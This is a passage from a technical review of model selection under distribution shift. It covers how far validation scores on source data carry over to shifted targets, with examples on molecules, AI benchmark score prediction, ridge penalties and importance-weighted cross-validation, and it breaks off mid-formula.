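Eight tuned methods, seven datasets and five random seeds gave 280 comparisons at each level of shift. The table gives the Spearman correlation between gains on validation data and gains on test data. The correlation is 1 when the two sets of gains have the same rank order and 0 when they show no tendency to rise together.

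| Test data | Correlation of validation gain with test gain | Tuned model beat the default |
|---|---|---|
| In distribution | 0.33 | 59% |
| Soft shift | 0.40 | 58% |
| Hard shift | 0.04 | 49% |

Source validation helped modestly in choosing settings when the target overlapped the source, but it did not help under hard shift, where the correlation was near zero. The choice of settings still mattered under hard shift. Changing a Gaussian process's kernel, which controls how its predictions behave away from the data, made one method's Winkler score 419 percent worse on the naval turbine and 60 percent better on the buildings. Source validation had favoured the change in both cases, because rows from the source could not show which kernel would behave better at higher speeds or with more glazing.

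These correlations are for intervals, and a setting can make an interval too narrow without worsening the prediction at its centre, so they are not direct evidence that gains in RMSE would fail to carry over. The 280 comparisons also come from only seven datasets, so they are far from independent. The hard-shift figure combines extrapolation with conditional shift.

### Molecules with extreme properties

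Chemists often use regression models to look for molecules with better properties than any already known, so the most interesting predictions are for unusual molecules. *BOOM* (Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on ten properties calculated from quantum mechanics, including density, heat of formation and dipole moment (a measure of how unevenly charge is spread across a molecule). The best model's average error was three times as high out of distribution as in distribution.

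For each property, the out-of-distribution test set contains the molecules with the rarest values, as measured by a smooth density curve fitted to that property's values. It holds the rarest 10 percent for eight of the properties and the rarest 1,000 of about 10,200 molecules for the other two. Most of these molecules lie at the two extremes of the property's range. A random sample of the remaining molecules served as the in-distribution test set.

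This split is on outputs, whereas covariate shift is a change in inputs. The difference matters when outcomes are noisy, because selecting extreme outcomes also selects rows with extreme noise. This changes the average outcome at a given input, so the shift is partly in the distribution of outcomes given inputs. Calculated properties have almost no noise, but omitting a relevant input from the model has the same effect. For instance, many of the models use data on which atoms are bonded but not on how the molecule is arranged in space.

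Testing on extreme outcomes raises the error of even the best possible model for the given inputs, because its predictions vary less than the outcomes do. Suppose a model has an $R^2$ of 0.9 and that outcomes and predictions are jointly normal. Its overall RMSE is 0.32 standard deviations of the outcome. For outcomes two standard deviations above the mean, its predictions are too low by 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the RMSE is 0.36, which is 14 percent higher. Testing on extreme outcomes therefore cannot by itself explain a threefold gap in an accurate model. With an $R^2$ of 0.5, the RMSE would rise by 58 percent.

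The gap also varied by property and by how a model represents molecules. The table compares models that use three-dimensional structure with models that represent a molecule as a string of text. Each entry gives the average RMSE in distribution and out of distribution, with the ratio in brackets.

| Property | 3D models | Text models |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.012 → 0.025 (2.0) | 0.016 → 0.117 (7.2) |
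| Heat of formation | 11.1 → 21.8 (2.0) | 22.9 → 99.7 (4.4) |
| Dipole moment | 0.37 → 2.28 (6.2) | 0.71 → 2.77 (3.9) |

For dipole moment, the 3D models have the larger ratio of out-of-distribution to in-distribution error but the smaller error on both test sets. Their ratio is high because their in-distribution error is so low. A model can have a small ratio because it already did poorly in distribution, so a user choosing between models should compare their errors on the target domain.

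No model did well out of distribution on dipole moment or on three properties related to the energies of a molecule's electrons. Antoniuk and colleagues suspect this is because none of the models has explicit information about electronic structure. The weaker models usually distinguished unusual molecules from the rest but predicted values for them near the edge of the training range, much as a tree ensemble does.

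Pretraining on a large collection of molecules without property labels lowered the in-distribution RMSE of three text models by 12 to 35 percent but barely changed their average RMSE on the extreme molecules. Across all models and properties, in-distribution and out-of-distribution errors were moderately related, though Antoniuk and colleagues could not detect a relationship for dipole moment.

They also chose one model's settings by its error on the extreme molecules. This is oracle selection, which a user could not do before finding such molecules. It cut the error by 60 percent for density and 23 percent for heat of formation, but large gaps remained for most properties. Adding some of the extreme molecules to the training data helped more consistently. It improved predictions for seven of the eight properties tested, even when those molecules made up only about 4 percent of the data.

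### Predicting the benchmark scores of stronger AI models

A similar problem arises in evaluating AI models. Running a large model on a benchmark with thousands of questions is expensive, so developers can instead ask a new model a few of the questions and use regression to predict its full score. Each row in the training data represents an older model, the inputs show which of the selected questions it answered correctly, and the outcome is its score on the whole benchmark. New models are often stronger than every model in the training data.

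*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results for at least 84 models. One test fitted the methods to a random three quarters of the models and predicted the scores of the rest. The other fitted the methods to the weakest half and predicted the scores of the strongest 30 percent. The table shows the average absolute error, in percentage points, for four of the methods when each new model answered 50 questions.

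| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on 50 random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Ridge regression on 50 random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Ridge regression, questions chosen by cross-validation | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. In the cross-validated version, Zhang and colleagues drew 10,000 random sets of questions and kept the set with the best cross-validation result. This version was the most accurate method for models similar to those it was fitted on, but for stronger models its error was nearly three times that of a plain average. Asking more questions did little to reduce that error, which was still 11.1 points with 200 questions, while the plain average's error fell to 2.0. Most of the regression's error therefore came from applying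 a pattern fitted on weaker models to stronger ones, and only a little came from having too few questions.

AIPW held up because it uses regression in a different way. For each new model, it fits a regression across questions, predicting whether the new model will answer a question correctly from how the older models did on it. If $n$ of the benchmark's $N$ questions have been asked, the estimated score is

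$$\bar s_{\text{asked}}+\Big(1-\frac nN\Big)\Big(\bar p_{\text{unasked}}-\bar p_{\text{asked}}\Big),$$

where $\bar s_{\text{asked}}$ is the new model's actual average on the asked questions and the two $\bar p$ terms are its average predicted scores on the unasked and asked questions. If every prediction is too low by the same amount, the error cancels in the subtraction. The asked questions are also a random sample of the benchmark, so the regression is trained and used on rows from the same distribution. The new model may be unlike the old ones, but its own answers anchor the estimate. When the older models' answers predict little about the new one's, AIPW offers little improvement over the plain average.

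The strong models in this test, like the molecules in BOOM, were selected by the outcome being predicted. Among models with the same answers to the 50 questions, those in the strong group will tend to have higher full scores, so part of the shift is in the distribution of full scores given the answers. The real task also involves this kind of shift, since a developer wants to know the score of a model that may be better than one would predict from its answers to a few old questions.

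The choice of method also mattered a great deal in later work. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) obtained better in-distribution predictions with kernel ridge regression, which can also use combinations of answers. But its predictions were too high for the weakest models and too low for the strongest. Bowyer and colleagues advise against using their selected questions for models much better or worse than those in the training data. They found that Zhang and colleagues' approach worked best for stronger models, although it was less accurate than theirs in distribution.

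In *ZipBench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) built shortened benchmarks using the weakest 75 percent of available models and tested them on stronger ones. The average error was 3.2 points for their own method, 3.9 for the earlier tinyBenchmarks, and 27.6 for a linear version of SparseEval. Their method takes a weighted average of the new model's actual answers to representative questions, so it does not need to extrapolate a regression from old scores to new ones. Their shift was also probably milder than that of Zhang and colleagues, who left a gap between the weak models they fitted on and the strong ones they predicted.

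Inaccurate score estimates can still rank models correctly. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) argues that rankings from a subset of tasks are more robust than predicted scores, even when the agents are newer or use different supporting software. If agents with higher full scores also score higher on the subset, the ranking is correct even when the level and scale of the predicted scores are wrong. A developer who only wants to know which of two agents is better may therefore need less accurate predictions than one who must report a score.

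### What separates small gaps from large ones?

Leaving the range of the training data does not always cause a large gap. The power plant's hottest hours and the yachts' highest speeds were both entirely outside the training data, yet RMSE grew 1.4-fold for the plant and 70-fold for the yachts. This difference depends partly on how the outcome behaves beyond the cut-off. Hull resistance climbs steeply at high speed, and no interval from the tree-based methods contained the true value for any fast yacht. For the power plant, a neural network gave the best intervals, as one might expect if output kept changing roughly linearly with temperature.

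The size of the in-distribution error matters just as much to the ratio. If a shift adds 1 to a model's mean squared error, an RMSE of 1 becomes 1.41, a 1.4-fold rise, while an RMSE of 0.0143 becomes 1.0001, a 70-fold rise. This probably helps explain why the three largest ratios in the engineering study came from simulators and a towing tank, where outcomes have little noise, while the three datasets of ordinary physical measurements had ratios from 1.4 to 3.6. An analyst should therefore look at the increase in the outcome's own units as well as the ratio.

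The gap also depends on whether the method has any information about the target domain. With fifty answers from a new AI model, AIPW's error stayed close to its in-distribution level, and including a small share of extreme molecules in the training data improved most of the chemical predictions. Neither tuning on source data nor large-scale pretraining helped nearly as much.

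## Does in-distribution validation also choose the wrong model?

Sometimes it does, but validation can select the right model even when its estimate of that model's error is far off. If every candidate's RMSE doubles on the new domain, the validation scores are all far too low, but the models stay in the same order. This is a *level error*. An analyst chooses the wrong model only if there is a *ranking error*, where the validation scores put the models in the wrong order.

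A small example shows how the order can change. Suppose that 90 percent of source rows are easy to predict and 10 percent are hard, while the target is half and half. Models A and B have the following mean squared errors on the two groups:

| Model | Easy rows (MSE) | Hard rows (MSE) | RMSE on source | RMSE on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 25 | 1.84 | 3.61 |
| B | 4 | 9 | 2.12 | 2.55 |

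An analyst who uses cross-validation picks A, which is better on the source but has twice the mean squared error of B on the target. A smaller shift can also make B the better model. If a share $h$ of the rows is hard, the mean squared errors are $1+24h$ for A and $4+5h$ for B, so B is better when more than about 16 percent of the rows are hard.

Under covariate shift, the difference between two models' mean squared errors in a domain is the average of $R_A(x)-R_B(x)$ over that domain's inputs, where $R_A(x)$ and $R_B(x)$ are the models' expected squared errors at input $x$. Noise in the outcomes cancels, as in Wager's comparison, so noisier outcomes at the target's inputs can make validation understate both models' errors but cannot change their ranking. If A is better at every input, it has the lower error for any distribution of inputs. The ranking can change only if each model is better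 at some inputs and the target has more of the inputs where the model with the higher source error is better.

The order also reversed in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark predictions. Ridge regression beat a plain average for familiar kinds of AI model but did worse than the average for stronger ones.

### Tuning the penalty in ridge regression

Often the candidates are settings of a single method. For ridge regression, the effect of a shift on the best setting can be worked out in detail. Ridge regression chooses the coefficients $b_1,\dots,b_p$ that minimise

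$$\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-b^\top x_i\big)^2+\lambda\big(b_1^2+\dots+b_p^2\big).$$

A larger penalty $\lambda$ shrinks the coefficients towards zero. This makes them less sensitive to noise in the training data but also biases them. Analysts usually try a range of penalties and keep the one with the lowest cross-validation error.

Suppose first that the true relation is linear and the inputs are uncorrelated with mean zero. Input $j$ has variance $v_j$ in the training data and true coefficient $\beta_j$, and the noise variance is $\sigma^2$. The expected squared error of the fitted coefficient is

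$$\frac{\lambda^2\beta_j^2+n\sigma^2v_j}{(nv_j+\lambda)^2},$$

which is smallest at $\lambda=\sigma^2/\beta_j^2$. Small coefficients call for a heavy penalty, because shrinking them costs little. Ridge regression applies one penalty to all of them, so the best value is a compromise that depends on how much each input varies where the model is used.

For example, take two inputs with coefficients 2 and 0.2 and a noise variance of 1. The best penalty is 0.25 for the first coefficient and 25 for the second. With 20 training rows and both inputs varying equally, the best single penalty on the source is about 0.5. If only the second input varies in the target, the best penalty there is 25. Using 0.5, which is 50 times too small, more than doubles the squared error from the coefficients, from 0.022 to 0.048. But the total mean squared error rises by only 2.5 percent, because the noise is so much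 larger.

If all the coefficients are the same size, the best penalty is the same for each of them, so a shift in the inputs does not change which penalty is best. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) prove a more general version in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*. When the true coefficients are random and have no preferred direction, the penalty that is best on average for the source is also best for any other distribution of inputs. Ordinary tuning on source data then works despite the shift, though Patil et al. warn that such coefficients are seldom realistic.

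### When the best penalty is larger than the source suggests

Kouw and Loog (2016), in *On Regularization Parameter Estimation under Covariate Shift*, studied a case in which a straight line is the wrong model. Their data had one input and two classes, labelled −1 and +1, and they fitted the labels as numbers by ridge regression. The source classes were centred at −1 and 1, each with a variance of 1, and the target classes had the same centres but a different variance. The table gives the average penalty chosen by each of three methods, for five of the six target variances they tried.

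| Variance of target classes | Source validation | Source validation, weighted by true density ratio | Best on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | −33 | −24 |
| 1 (no shift) | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 46 | 102 |
| 3 | 4 | 72 | 207 |
| 4 | 4 | 77 | 296 |

The average label follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and +1. On the source, the best line has a slope of 0.5. Over a wider range of inputs, that line overshoots the flat ends of the curve, so a larger penalty does better because it flattens the line. Validation on source rows does not reveal this. When the target is narrower than the source, the best line is steeper and the best penalty is lower.

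Kouw and Loog conclude that weighting the validation rows helps but is not enough, since even the true density ratio gave penalties well below the best ones. Their own set-up suggests a different reading. If the classes become more spread out around fixed centres, the probability of each class at a given input changes too, so this is partly a conditional shift. With 100 training rows, the fitted slope is about $100/(200+\lambda)$ and the best slope for a target with class variance $v$ is $1/(1+v)$. The best penalty is therefore about $100(v-1)$, or 100, 200 and 300 for the three wider targets, which is close to what they found. (The narrower target fits less well.)

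If the relation between the classes and the input had stayed the same as in the source, the same calculation would give best penalties of about 45, 75 and 103. Weighting gave 46, 72 and 77, so it corrected most of the covariate shift. The rest of the shortfall came mainly from a change in that relation, which weighting the inputs cannot correct.

Kouw and Loog also used records of heart-disease patients from four hospitals, tuning the penalty at one hospital and finding the best penalty at another. Across the 12 pairs of hospitals, validation at the first hospital chose average penalties between 0 and 5. The best penalty at the second was 500, the largest they tried, in seven pairs and between 289 and 488 in three more. In the last two pairs, it was negative on average but varied enormously between repetitions. They report the penalties but not the resulting errors, so it is unknown how much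 tuning at the wrong hospital increased the error. It is also unknown how much of the shift between hospitals was covariate shift.

Tripuraneni and colleagues found a similar pattern in their random-feature model. When the model had fewer random features than training rows and the shift was hard, the best penalty for the target was much larger than the best penalty for the source. The two penalties converged as the number of features grew, and in the limit the best penalty did not depend on the shift.

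### When the best penalty is negative

A shift can also make the penalty tuned on source data too large. In some cases the best penalty for the target is negative, which rewards large coefficients.

A negative penalty makes sense when there are more inputs than training rows. Many sets of coefficients then fit the training data perfectly, and the usual choice at $\lambda=0$ is the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, which already shrinks them. If the training inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variances, and there are 1.5 inputs per row, the fitted coefficients are on average only two thirds of their true size. A negative penalty undoes some of this shrinkage but makes the fit more sensitive to noise.

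Patil and colleagues work out when this is worthwhile under covariate shift, for large datasets. Here $\phi=p/n$ is the ratio of inputs to training rows, $\Sigma_T$ is the covariance matrix of the target inputs, and $s$ is their average variance.

- If $\phi<1$, the best penalty is never negative.
- If $\phi>1$ and the target inputs are uncorrelated with equal variances, the best penalty is positive.
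- If $\phi>1$ and the training inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, the best penalty is negative when

$$\frac{\beta^\top\Sigma_T\,\beta}{s}>\lVert\beta\rVert^2+\Big(\frac{\phi}{\phi-1}\Big)^3\sigma^2.$$

The printed condition divides the terms in $\beta$ by $p$ but not the noise term, which makes it stricter than their formula for the error requires. The left-hand side would equal $\lVert\beta\rVert^2$ if the target inputs varied equally in every direction. The condition therefore requires the target inputs to vary more than average in the directions that affect the outcome most, by a margin that grows with the noise. In one of their examples, $\phi$ is 1.5, $\lVert\beta\rVert^2$ is 0.5 and the noise variance is 0.01. The right-hand side is 0.77 and the left-hand side is about 0.83, so the best penalty for the target is negative. The best penalty for the source is positive, so tuning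 on source data would choose a penalty with the wrong sign.

Conditional shift can make a negative penalty best even when there are fewer inputs than rows. For example, if there is little noise and the true coefficients are twice as large in the target, the source-trained coefficients are too small, and a negative penalty helps by enlarging them. Patil and colleagues also trained ridge regression to predict the value of a handwritten digit from its image. The best penalty was 1.03 with all digits in the test set and −0.48 after they removed the 2s, 3s and 4s from it. This removal selects test images by outcome, so it is not a pure covariate shift.

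### Why source and target errors often rise and fall together

In many settings, though, the models that do best on the source also do best on the target. LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2022), in *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*, give an exact condition for this to hold in ridge-penalised linear models. They assume many input variables, many rows, and Gaussian inputs with equal variance in every direction in which the training inputs vary.

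A model's source error, leaving out noise in the test outcomes, then has two parts. One is bias, $B$, from shrinking the coefficients. The other is variance, $V$, from noise in the training data. On the target, each part is multiplied by its own factor:

$$\text{source error}=B+V,\qquad \text{target error}=\gamma B+\kappa V+\text{constant}.$$

The factor $\kappa$ is the average target variance across the training directions, and $\gamma$ is the same average with more weight on directions where the true coefficients are large. The constant comes from directions that are absent from the training data and is the same for every model. If $\gamma=\kappa$, the target error is a linear function of the source error, so the models have the same ranking on both. If they differ, two models with the same source error can have different target errors because one has more bias and the other more variance.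 LeJeune and colleagues prove that a consistent ordering exists if and only if $\gamma=\kappa$. The ordering then holds even when the models differ in penalty, number of training rows or training loss.

This also unifies the results on penalties. If $\gamma$ is larger than $\kappa$, bias matters more on the target than on the source, which favours a smaller, sometimes negative, penalty. If $\kappa$ is larger, variance matters more and the best penalty is larger.

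Tripuraneni and colleagues prove a linear relation between source and target error for models that differ in their number of random features. The relation is exact with no penalty and more random features than training rows. Its slope is never negative, so a larger model that improves on the source does not get worse on the target. For hard shifts the slope is at least 1. The relation stays nearly linear with a small penalty, but it is strongly curved when there are fewer features than rows. They assume that the true coefficients are random and favour no direction, in which case $\gamma$ and $\kappa$ are equal.

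The largest body of evidence comes from image classification. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours and random forests to large neural networks, and compared their accuracy on in-distribution and shifted test sets. On a scale that stretches differences near 0 and 100 percent, a straight line relating the two accuracies had an $R^2$ of 0.997 for 1,060 models tested on a re-collected version of the image dataset CIFAR-10, and 0.984 for 162 models tested on satellite images from later years. Changing a model's settings, training time or amount of training data moved it along the same line.

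There is similar but less extensive evidence for regression. LeJeune and colleagues measured the squared error of the box coordinates that neural networks predict when locating objects in photographs. All the networks did worse on photographs from a second dataset, but the errors on the two datasets were approximately linearly related.

These correlations make choosing a model by source score look safer than it is, because they cover models of very different quality, from nearest neighbours to modern networks. An analyst usually has to choose between a few candidates with similar scores, and their order can change on the new domain even when $R^2$ is 0.98 across the whole range.

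### When the order changes

Miller and colleagues found several shifts for which the linear relationship was weak or absent. In detecting tumours in tissue images, models with 95 percent accuracy on images from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50 to 95 percent at a new one. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images gave an $R^2$ of only 0.44, but this rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images. Their theory for a simplified classification problem predicts this difference, because matching noise only rescales the variation in the inputs, while ordinary random noise makes some directions more important relative to others. This is much like the difference between $\gamma=\kappa$ and $\gamma\neq\kappa$.

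The relation can even turn negative, so that models with higher source accuracy have lower target accuracy. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that mislabelled training data combined with nuisance features (inputs irrelevant to the true label) can be enough to cause this. Their proof gives conditions for a large target error in linear classification, but does not cover regression.

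For regression, recent evidence comes from drug discovery. In *Beyond Random Splits*, Chung, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 12 neural network designs on about 719,000 measurements of how strongly a drug molecule binds to a protein. The designs combine four ways of representing the molecule with three ways of summarising the protein. They ranked the designs on four kinds of new data by RMSE, in base-10 log units of binding strength. The table compares each ranking with the one for molecules built on a new scaffold, or core structure, using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

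| New in the validation data | Average RMSE | Kendall correlation with the scaffold ranking | Pairs of designs that swap order (of 66) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular scaffolds | 0.950 | – | – |
| Groups of similar molecules | 0.945 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Proteins | 1.299 | 0.39 | 20 |
| Both molecules and proteins | 1.321 | −0.55 | 51 |

The average RMSE was nearly the same for new proteins as for new pairs of molecule and protein, but the rankings of the designs in these two settings were negatively correlated. The design that ranked first in the other three settings ranked last when both molecule and protein were new. Choosing it for that setting would have raised the RMSE by 0.092, or about 7 percent, compared with the best design.

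This reversal kept its direction when Chung and colleagues retrained with different random seeds. The setting in which everything was new also had fewer training rows, but cutting the new-protein training data to the same size did not reproduce the reversal. The researchers retrained every design for each setting, so their results concern the choice of a design rather than of a fitted model. They did not include a random split, but they do show that a validation set from one kind of new domain can be a poor guide to another. *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) gives a related warning, based on tests with 60 cancer cell lines, that choosing models by their results on new scaffolds could lead to worse choices for later use.

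Source data can also mislead an analyst who is deciding which model to trust at each input. In *When Does Dynamic Ensembling Pay Off?*, Zhou and Lin (2026) trained five regression models on house prices in southern California and applied them further north. For each input, they estimated each model's accuracy from errors on southern validation rows and gave more weight to the models that seemed more accurate. The mean squared error in the north was about 50 percent higher than with equal weights. This is consistent with Lawal and colleagues' finding that tuning gains on source data had almost no correlation with gains under hard shift.

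A few hundred labelled rows from the target can prevent such mistakes. Zhou and Lin had 512, and used 215 of them to fit a fixed blend of the models and six more flexible combinations. They switched to a flexible combination only if it was clearly better than the blend on another 92 rows. In three runs on each of four new datasets, they kept the blend ten times and switched twice. The two switches lowered the mean squared error by 11 and 16 percent. In another run, the check rejected a combination whose error on the test data was 30 times that of the blend.

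Without target labels, an analyst can still compare the models' held-out source errors in each region of the inputs. If the same model leads in every region that the target covers, a pure covariate shift is unlikely to change the order. If the leader changes from region to region, as it does between the easy and hard rows in the example, the best choice depends on how common each region is in the target. The analyst can estimate this from the target's inputs alone, but can compare the models only in regions where the source has enough rows.

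## Can unlabelled inputs from the new domain correct the validation score?

Unlabelled inputs can often correct the validation score if the relation between inputs and outcome has not changed and the source has enough rows like those in the target. Inputs from a new domain usually arrive before outcomes do. A builder knows the recipe and age of the concrete in a new project before anyone crushes a sample to test its strength, and a hospital has its patients' records before it knows their outcomes. We can estimate the model's error on each kind of input from the source rows and how common each kind will be from the new inputs.

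### Weighting the held-out errors

Importance-weighted cross-validation, which Sugiyama and colleagues proposed in 2007, combines these two pieces of information. The analyst runs ordinary cross-validation but multiplies each squared error by the density ratio at that row's input before averaging:

$$\mathrm{IWCV}=\frac{w_1e_1^2+w_2e_2^2+\dots+w_ne_n^2}{n},\qquad w_i=\frac{p_T(x_i)}{p_S(x_i)}.$$

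If a kind of input is three times as common in the target as in the source, each of its validation rows gets a weight of 3. Without a shift, every weight is 1 and the result is the ordinary validation score.

In the example of models A and B, 90 percent of source rows are easy and 10 percent are hard, while the target is half and half. An easy row therefore gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 and a hard row gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. In a large sample, model A's weighted score is

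$$0.9\times0.556\times1+0.1\times5\times25=13,$$

and model B's is 6.5. These are the true mean squared errors on the target (RMSEs of 3.61 and 2.55), so the analyst now picks B.

### Why the weighted score is unbiased

The proof uses the leave-one-out version, in which each fold is a single row, and shows where each assumption matters. Let $\hat f_{-i}$ be the model fitted to the $n-1$ rows other than row $i$.

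1. Hold the other $n-1$ rows fixed. The model $\hat f_{-i}$ is then fixed too, and row $i$ is an independent draw from the source.
2. Let $R(x)$ be this model's expected squared error at input $x$, averaged over the noise in the outcome. Since the outcome depends on the inputs in the same way in both domains, $R(x)$ is the same function in both.
3. Average the weighted error over all the inputs that row $i$ might have had. The source density cancels:

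$$\int\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\,R(x)\,p_S(x)\,dx=\int R(x)\,p_T(x)\,dx.$$

4. The right-hand side is the error of $\hat f_{-i}$ on the target. Averaging it over all possible sets of $n-1$ training rows gives the target risk, which is the expected target error of a model trained on $n-1$ rows.
5. Every row gives the same value, so the average over the $n$ rows has that value as well.

The first step requires independent rows, and the second requires that there is no conditional shift. The third requires overlap, because the left-hand integral leaves out the model's error on inputs that never occur in the source. The analyst must also know the density ratio. The proof holds for any model and any measure of error, including misspecified models, neural networks and absolute error. With ten folds, the same argument gives the target risk of a model trained on nine tenths of the rows.

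An unbiased score is correct on average over many datasets, but the score from any one dataset can still be far off. Sugiyama and colleagues therefore warn that their proof does not guarantee good model selection.

### A test on simulated data

Sugiyama and colleagues tried the method on a regression problem with one input. The true function is the sinc function, $\sin(\pi x)/(\pi x)$, which falls from 1 at $x=0$ to a minimum near $x=1.4$, then rises to zero at $x=2$. Source inputs are Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and target inputs have mean 2 and standard deviation 0.25. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, and each training set has 150 rows.

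The model is a straight line, fitted by least squares with each training row weighted by its density ratio raised to a power $\lambda$. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives ordinary least squares, and $\lambda=1$ applies the full weights. Values in between leave some bias towards the source but make the fit less variable. Sugiyama and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation to choose among eleven values of $\lambda$ and repeated the experiment 1,000 times.

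| Method of choosing $\lambda$ | Mean squared error on target | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-validation | 0.356 | 0.086 |
| Importance-weighted cross-validation | 0.077 | 0.020 |
| Best value in hindsight | 0.069 | 0.011 |

All three figures include the noise variance of 0.0625. With that subtracted, the error from ordinary cross-validation is about 20 times the error from the weighted version. Ordinary cross-validation favours the ordinary line because it fits the source best, but that line slopes downwards where the target's curve rises.

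These results use the true densities. When Sugiyama and colleagues estimated the densities instead, using 100 unlabelled target inputs, the error rose only slightly. But estimating a density is much easier with one input variable than with many.

They also tested the method on a real classification problem, decoding a person's intended movements from electrical activity on the scalp, which changes between recording sessions. Of 14 datasets from five people, weighted cross-validation selected a better setting than ordinary cross-validation on three, lowering the error rate by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points. The two methods tied on the other eleven.

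Weighting helps to fit a model only if the model is misspecified. A very flexible model is less likely to be misspecified, but Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) point out in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* that such models have a large variance. An analyst still has to choose how flexible the model should be, usually by cross-validation, whose score is biased under covariate shift.

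### How many rows are left after weighting?

Unequal weights make a score noisier, because a few heavily weighted rows can dominate it. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted rows that would be about as informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(w_1+w_2+\dots+w_n)^2}{w_1^2+w_2^2+\dots+w_n^2}.$$

For 100 rows in the two-group example, the weights sum to 100 and their squares to 277.8, so the effective sample size is 100²/277.8 = 36. Ten hard rows carry half of the total weight. In the sinc experiment, the 150 rows have an effective sample size of only about 10. Weighted validation still worked there because the bad settings were much worse than the good ones.

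The effective sample size falls quickly as the number of inputs grows. Suppose the inputs are independent with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean of each is 0.5 higher in the target domain. With one input, 1,000 source rows have an effective sample size of about 780. With ten inputs it is about 82, and with twenty it is about 7. The density ratio is the product of the ratios for each input, so modest shifts in many inputs can make the weights very uneven.

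When the target is more spread out than the source, the weights can have infinite variance even if the two distributions overlap everywhere. For Gaussian inputs with the same mean, this happens once the target variance is at least twice the source variance. A single row far from the centre can then dominate the score, which stabilizes very slowly as data are added. The wider targets in Kouw and Loog's ridge experiment were of this kind.

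*Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses a bound on the variance of a weighted error. If the squared errors lie between 0 and 1, this bound implies that the weighted score has a variance of at most about $1/n_{\text{eff}}$. Iyengar and colleagues extend their confidence intervals for prediction error to covariate shift by splitting the data into batches, but only for models that converge fairly quickly as the amount of data grows.

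An analyst can keep more of the sample by weighting only on inputs that affect the size of the error. If a concrete model's error depends on age alone, weighting on the recipe as well makes the score noisier without removing any bias. Xu and Tibshirani mention similar earlier work that used prior knowledge of the directions in which the inputs had changed.

### Estimating the density ratio

In practice, nobody knows the density ratio. Estimating the source and target densities separately and dividing the target density by the source density works poorly with many input variables, because densities are hard to estimate in high dimensions and a small error in a tiny source density can change the ratio enormously.

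A classifier avoids estimating either density. As in Cai and colleagues' method for splitting a gap, the analyst trains it to predict the probability $g(x)$ that a row with input $x$ came from the target. Bayes' rule then converts this probability into a density ratio, where $n_S$ and $n_T$ are the numbers of source and target rows:

$$\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}=\frac{n_S}{n_T}\cdot\frac{g(x)}{1-g(x)}.$$

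Suppose the pool for the two-group example holds 1,000 rows from each domain. Of its 600 hard rows, 500 are from the target, so $g=0.833$ and the weight is 5. Of its 1,400 easy rows, 500 are from the target, so $g=0.357$ and the weight is 0.556.

The weights become less reliable as the domains become easier to separate. With equal numbers of rows from each domain, a source row with $g=0.99$ gets a weight of 99, and one with $g=0.995$ gets 199, so an increase of half a percentage point in the classifier's output roughly doubles the row's influence. The source rows used to train the classifier should also be separate from the ones it will weight, as in You and colleagues' procedure. Otherwise a flexible classifier can memorise the source rows and give them all weights near zero.

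Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues estimate the ratio directly, modelling it as a weighted sum of Gaussian functions centred on target inputs, with non-negative weights. They choose the weights to maximise the average logarithm of the ratio over the target inputs, subject to the ratio averaging 1 over the source inputs. In their simulations, this method tended to beat the alternatives, including one based on logistic regression.

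They choose the width of the bumps by cross-validation on the target inputs alone, before computing any prediction error. The order matters because an analyst who tuned the weights to minimise the weighted validation score could lower it simply by moving weight away from the rows with large errors.

The weights also provide a way to make the score less noisy. True weights average 1 over the source distribution, so if the held-out rows' weights average less than 1, the sample happens to contain too few target-like rows. You and colleagues correct for this with a control variate, a quantity with a known average that moves with the score:

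$$\text{corrected score}=\overline{we^2}-b\,(\bar w-1).$$

Here $\overline{we^2}$ is the weighted score, $\bar w$ is the average weight, and $b$ is the slope from a regression of the weighted errors on the weights. Suppose 100 rows from the two-group example include seven hard ones instead of ten. Model A's weighted score is then 9.3 instead of 13. The average weight is 0.867 and the slope is 28, so the correction adds 3.7 and brings the score back to 13. It recovers 13 exactly only because every row in a group has the same squared error in this example. When You and colleagues reran the sinc experiment, their score had a clearly smaller standard deviation than the ordinary importance-weighted score.

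### Simulating outcomes for the target inputs

Xu and Tibshirani avoid weights altogether. Their method, a parametric bootstrap, simulates outcomes for the target inputs from a model fitted to the source:

1. Fit a model to the source data and estimate the noise variance.
2. Use the fitted model and random noise to generate artificial outcomes for both the source inputs and the target inputs.
3. Refit the model to the source inputs and their artificial outcomes.
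4. Measure the refitted model's error on the artificial target outcomes.
5. Repeat many times and average the errors.

A second version estimates the error at the source inputs with a standard formula and uses the simulation only to estimate the difference in error between target and source inputs.

For ordinary least squares with a correct linear model, the answer has a closed form. If the target inputs have mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma_T$, and $\hat\Sigma_S$ is the average of $x_ix_i^\top$ over the $n$ source rows, the expected squared error is

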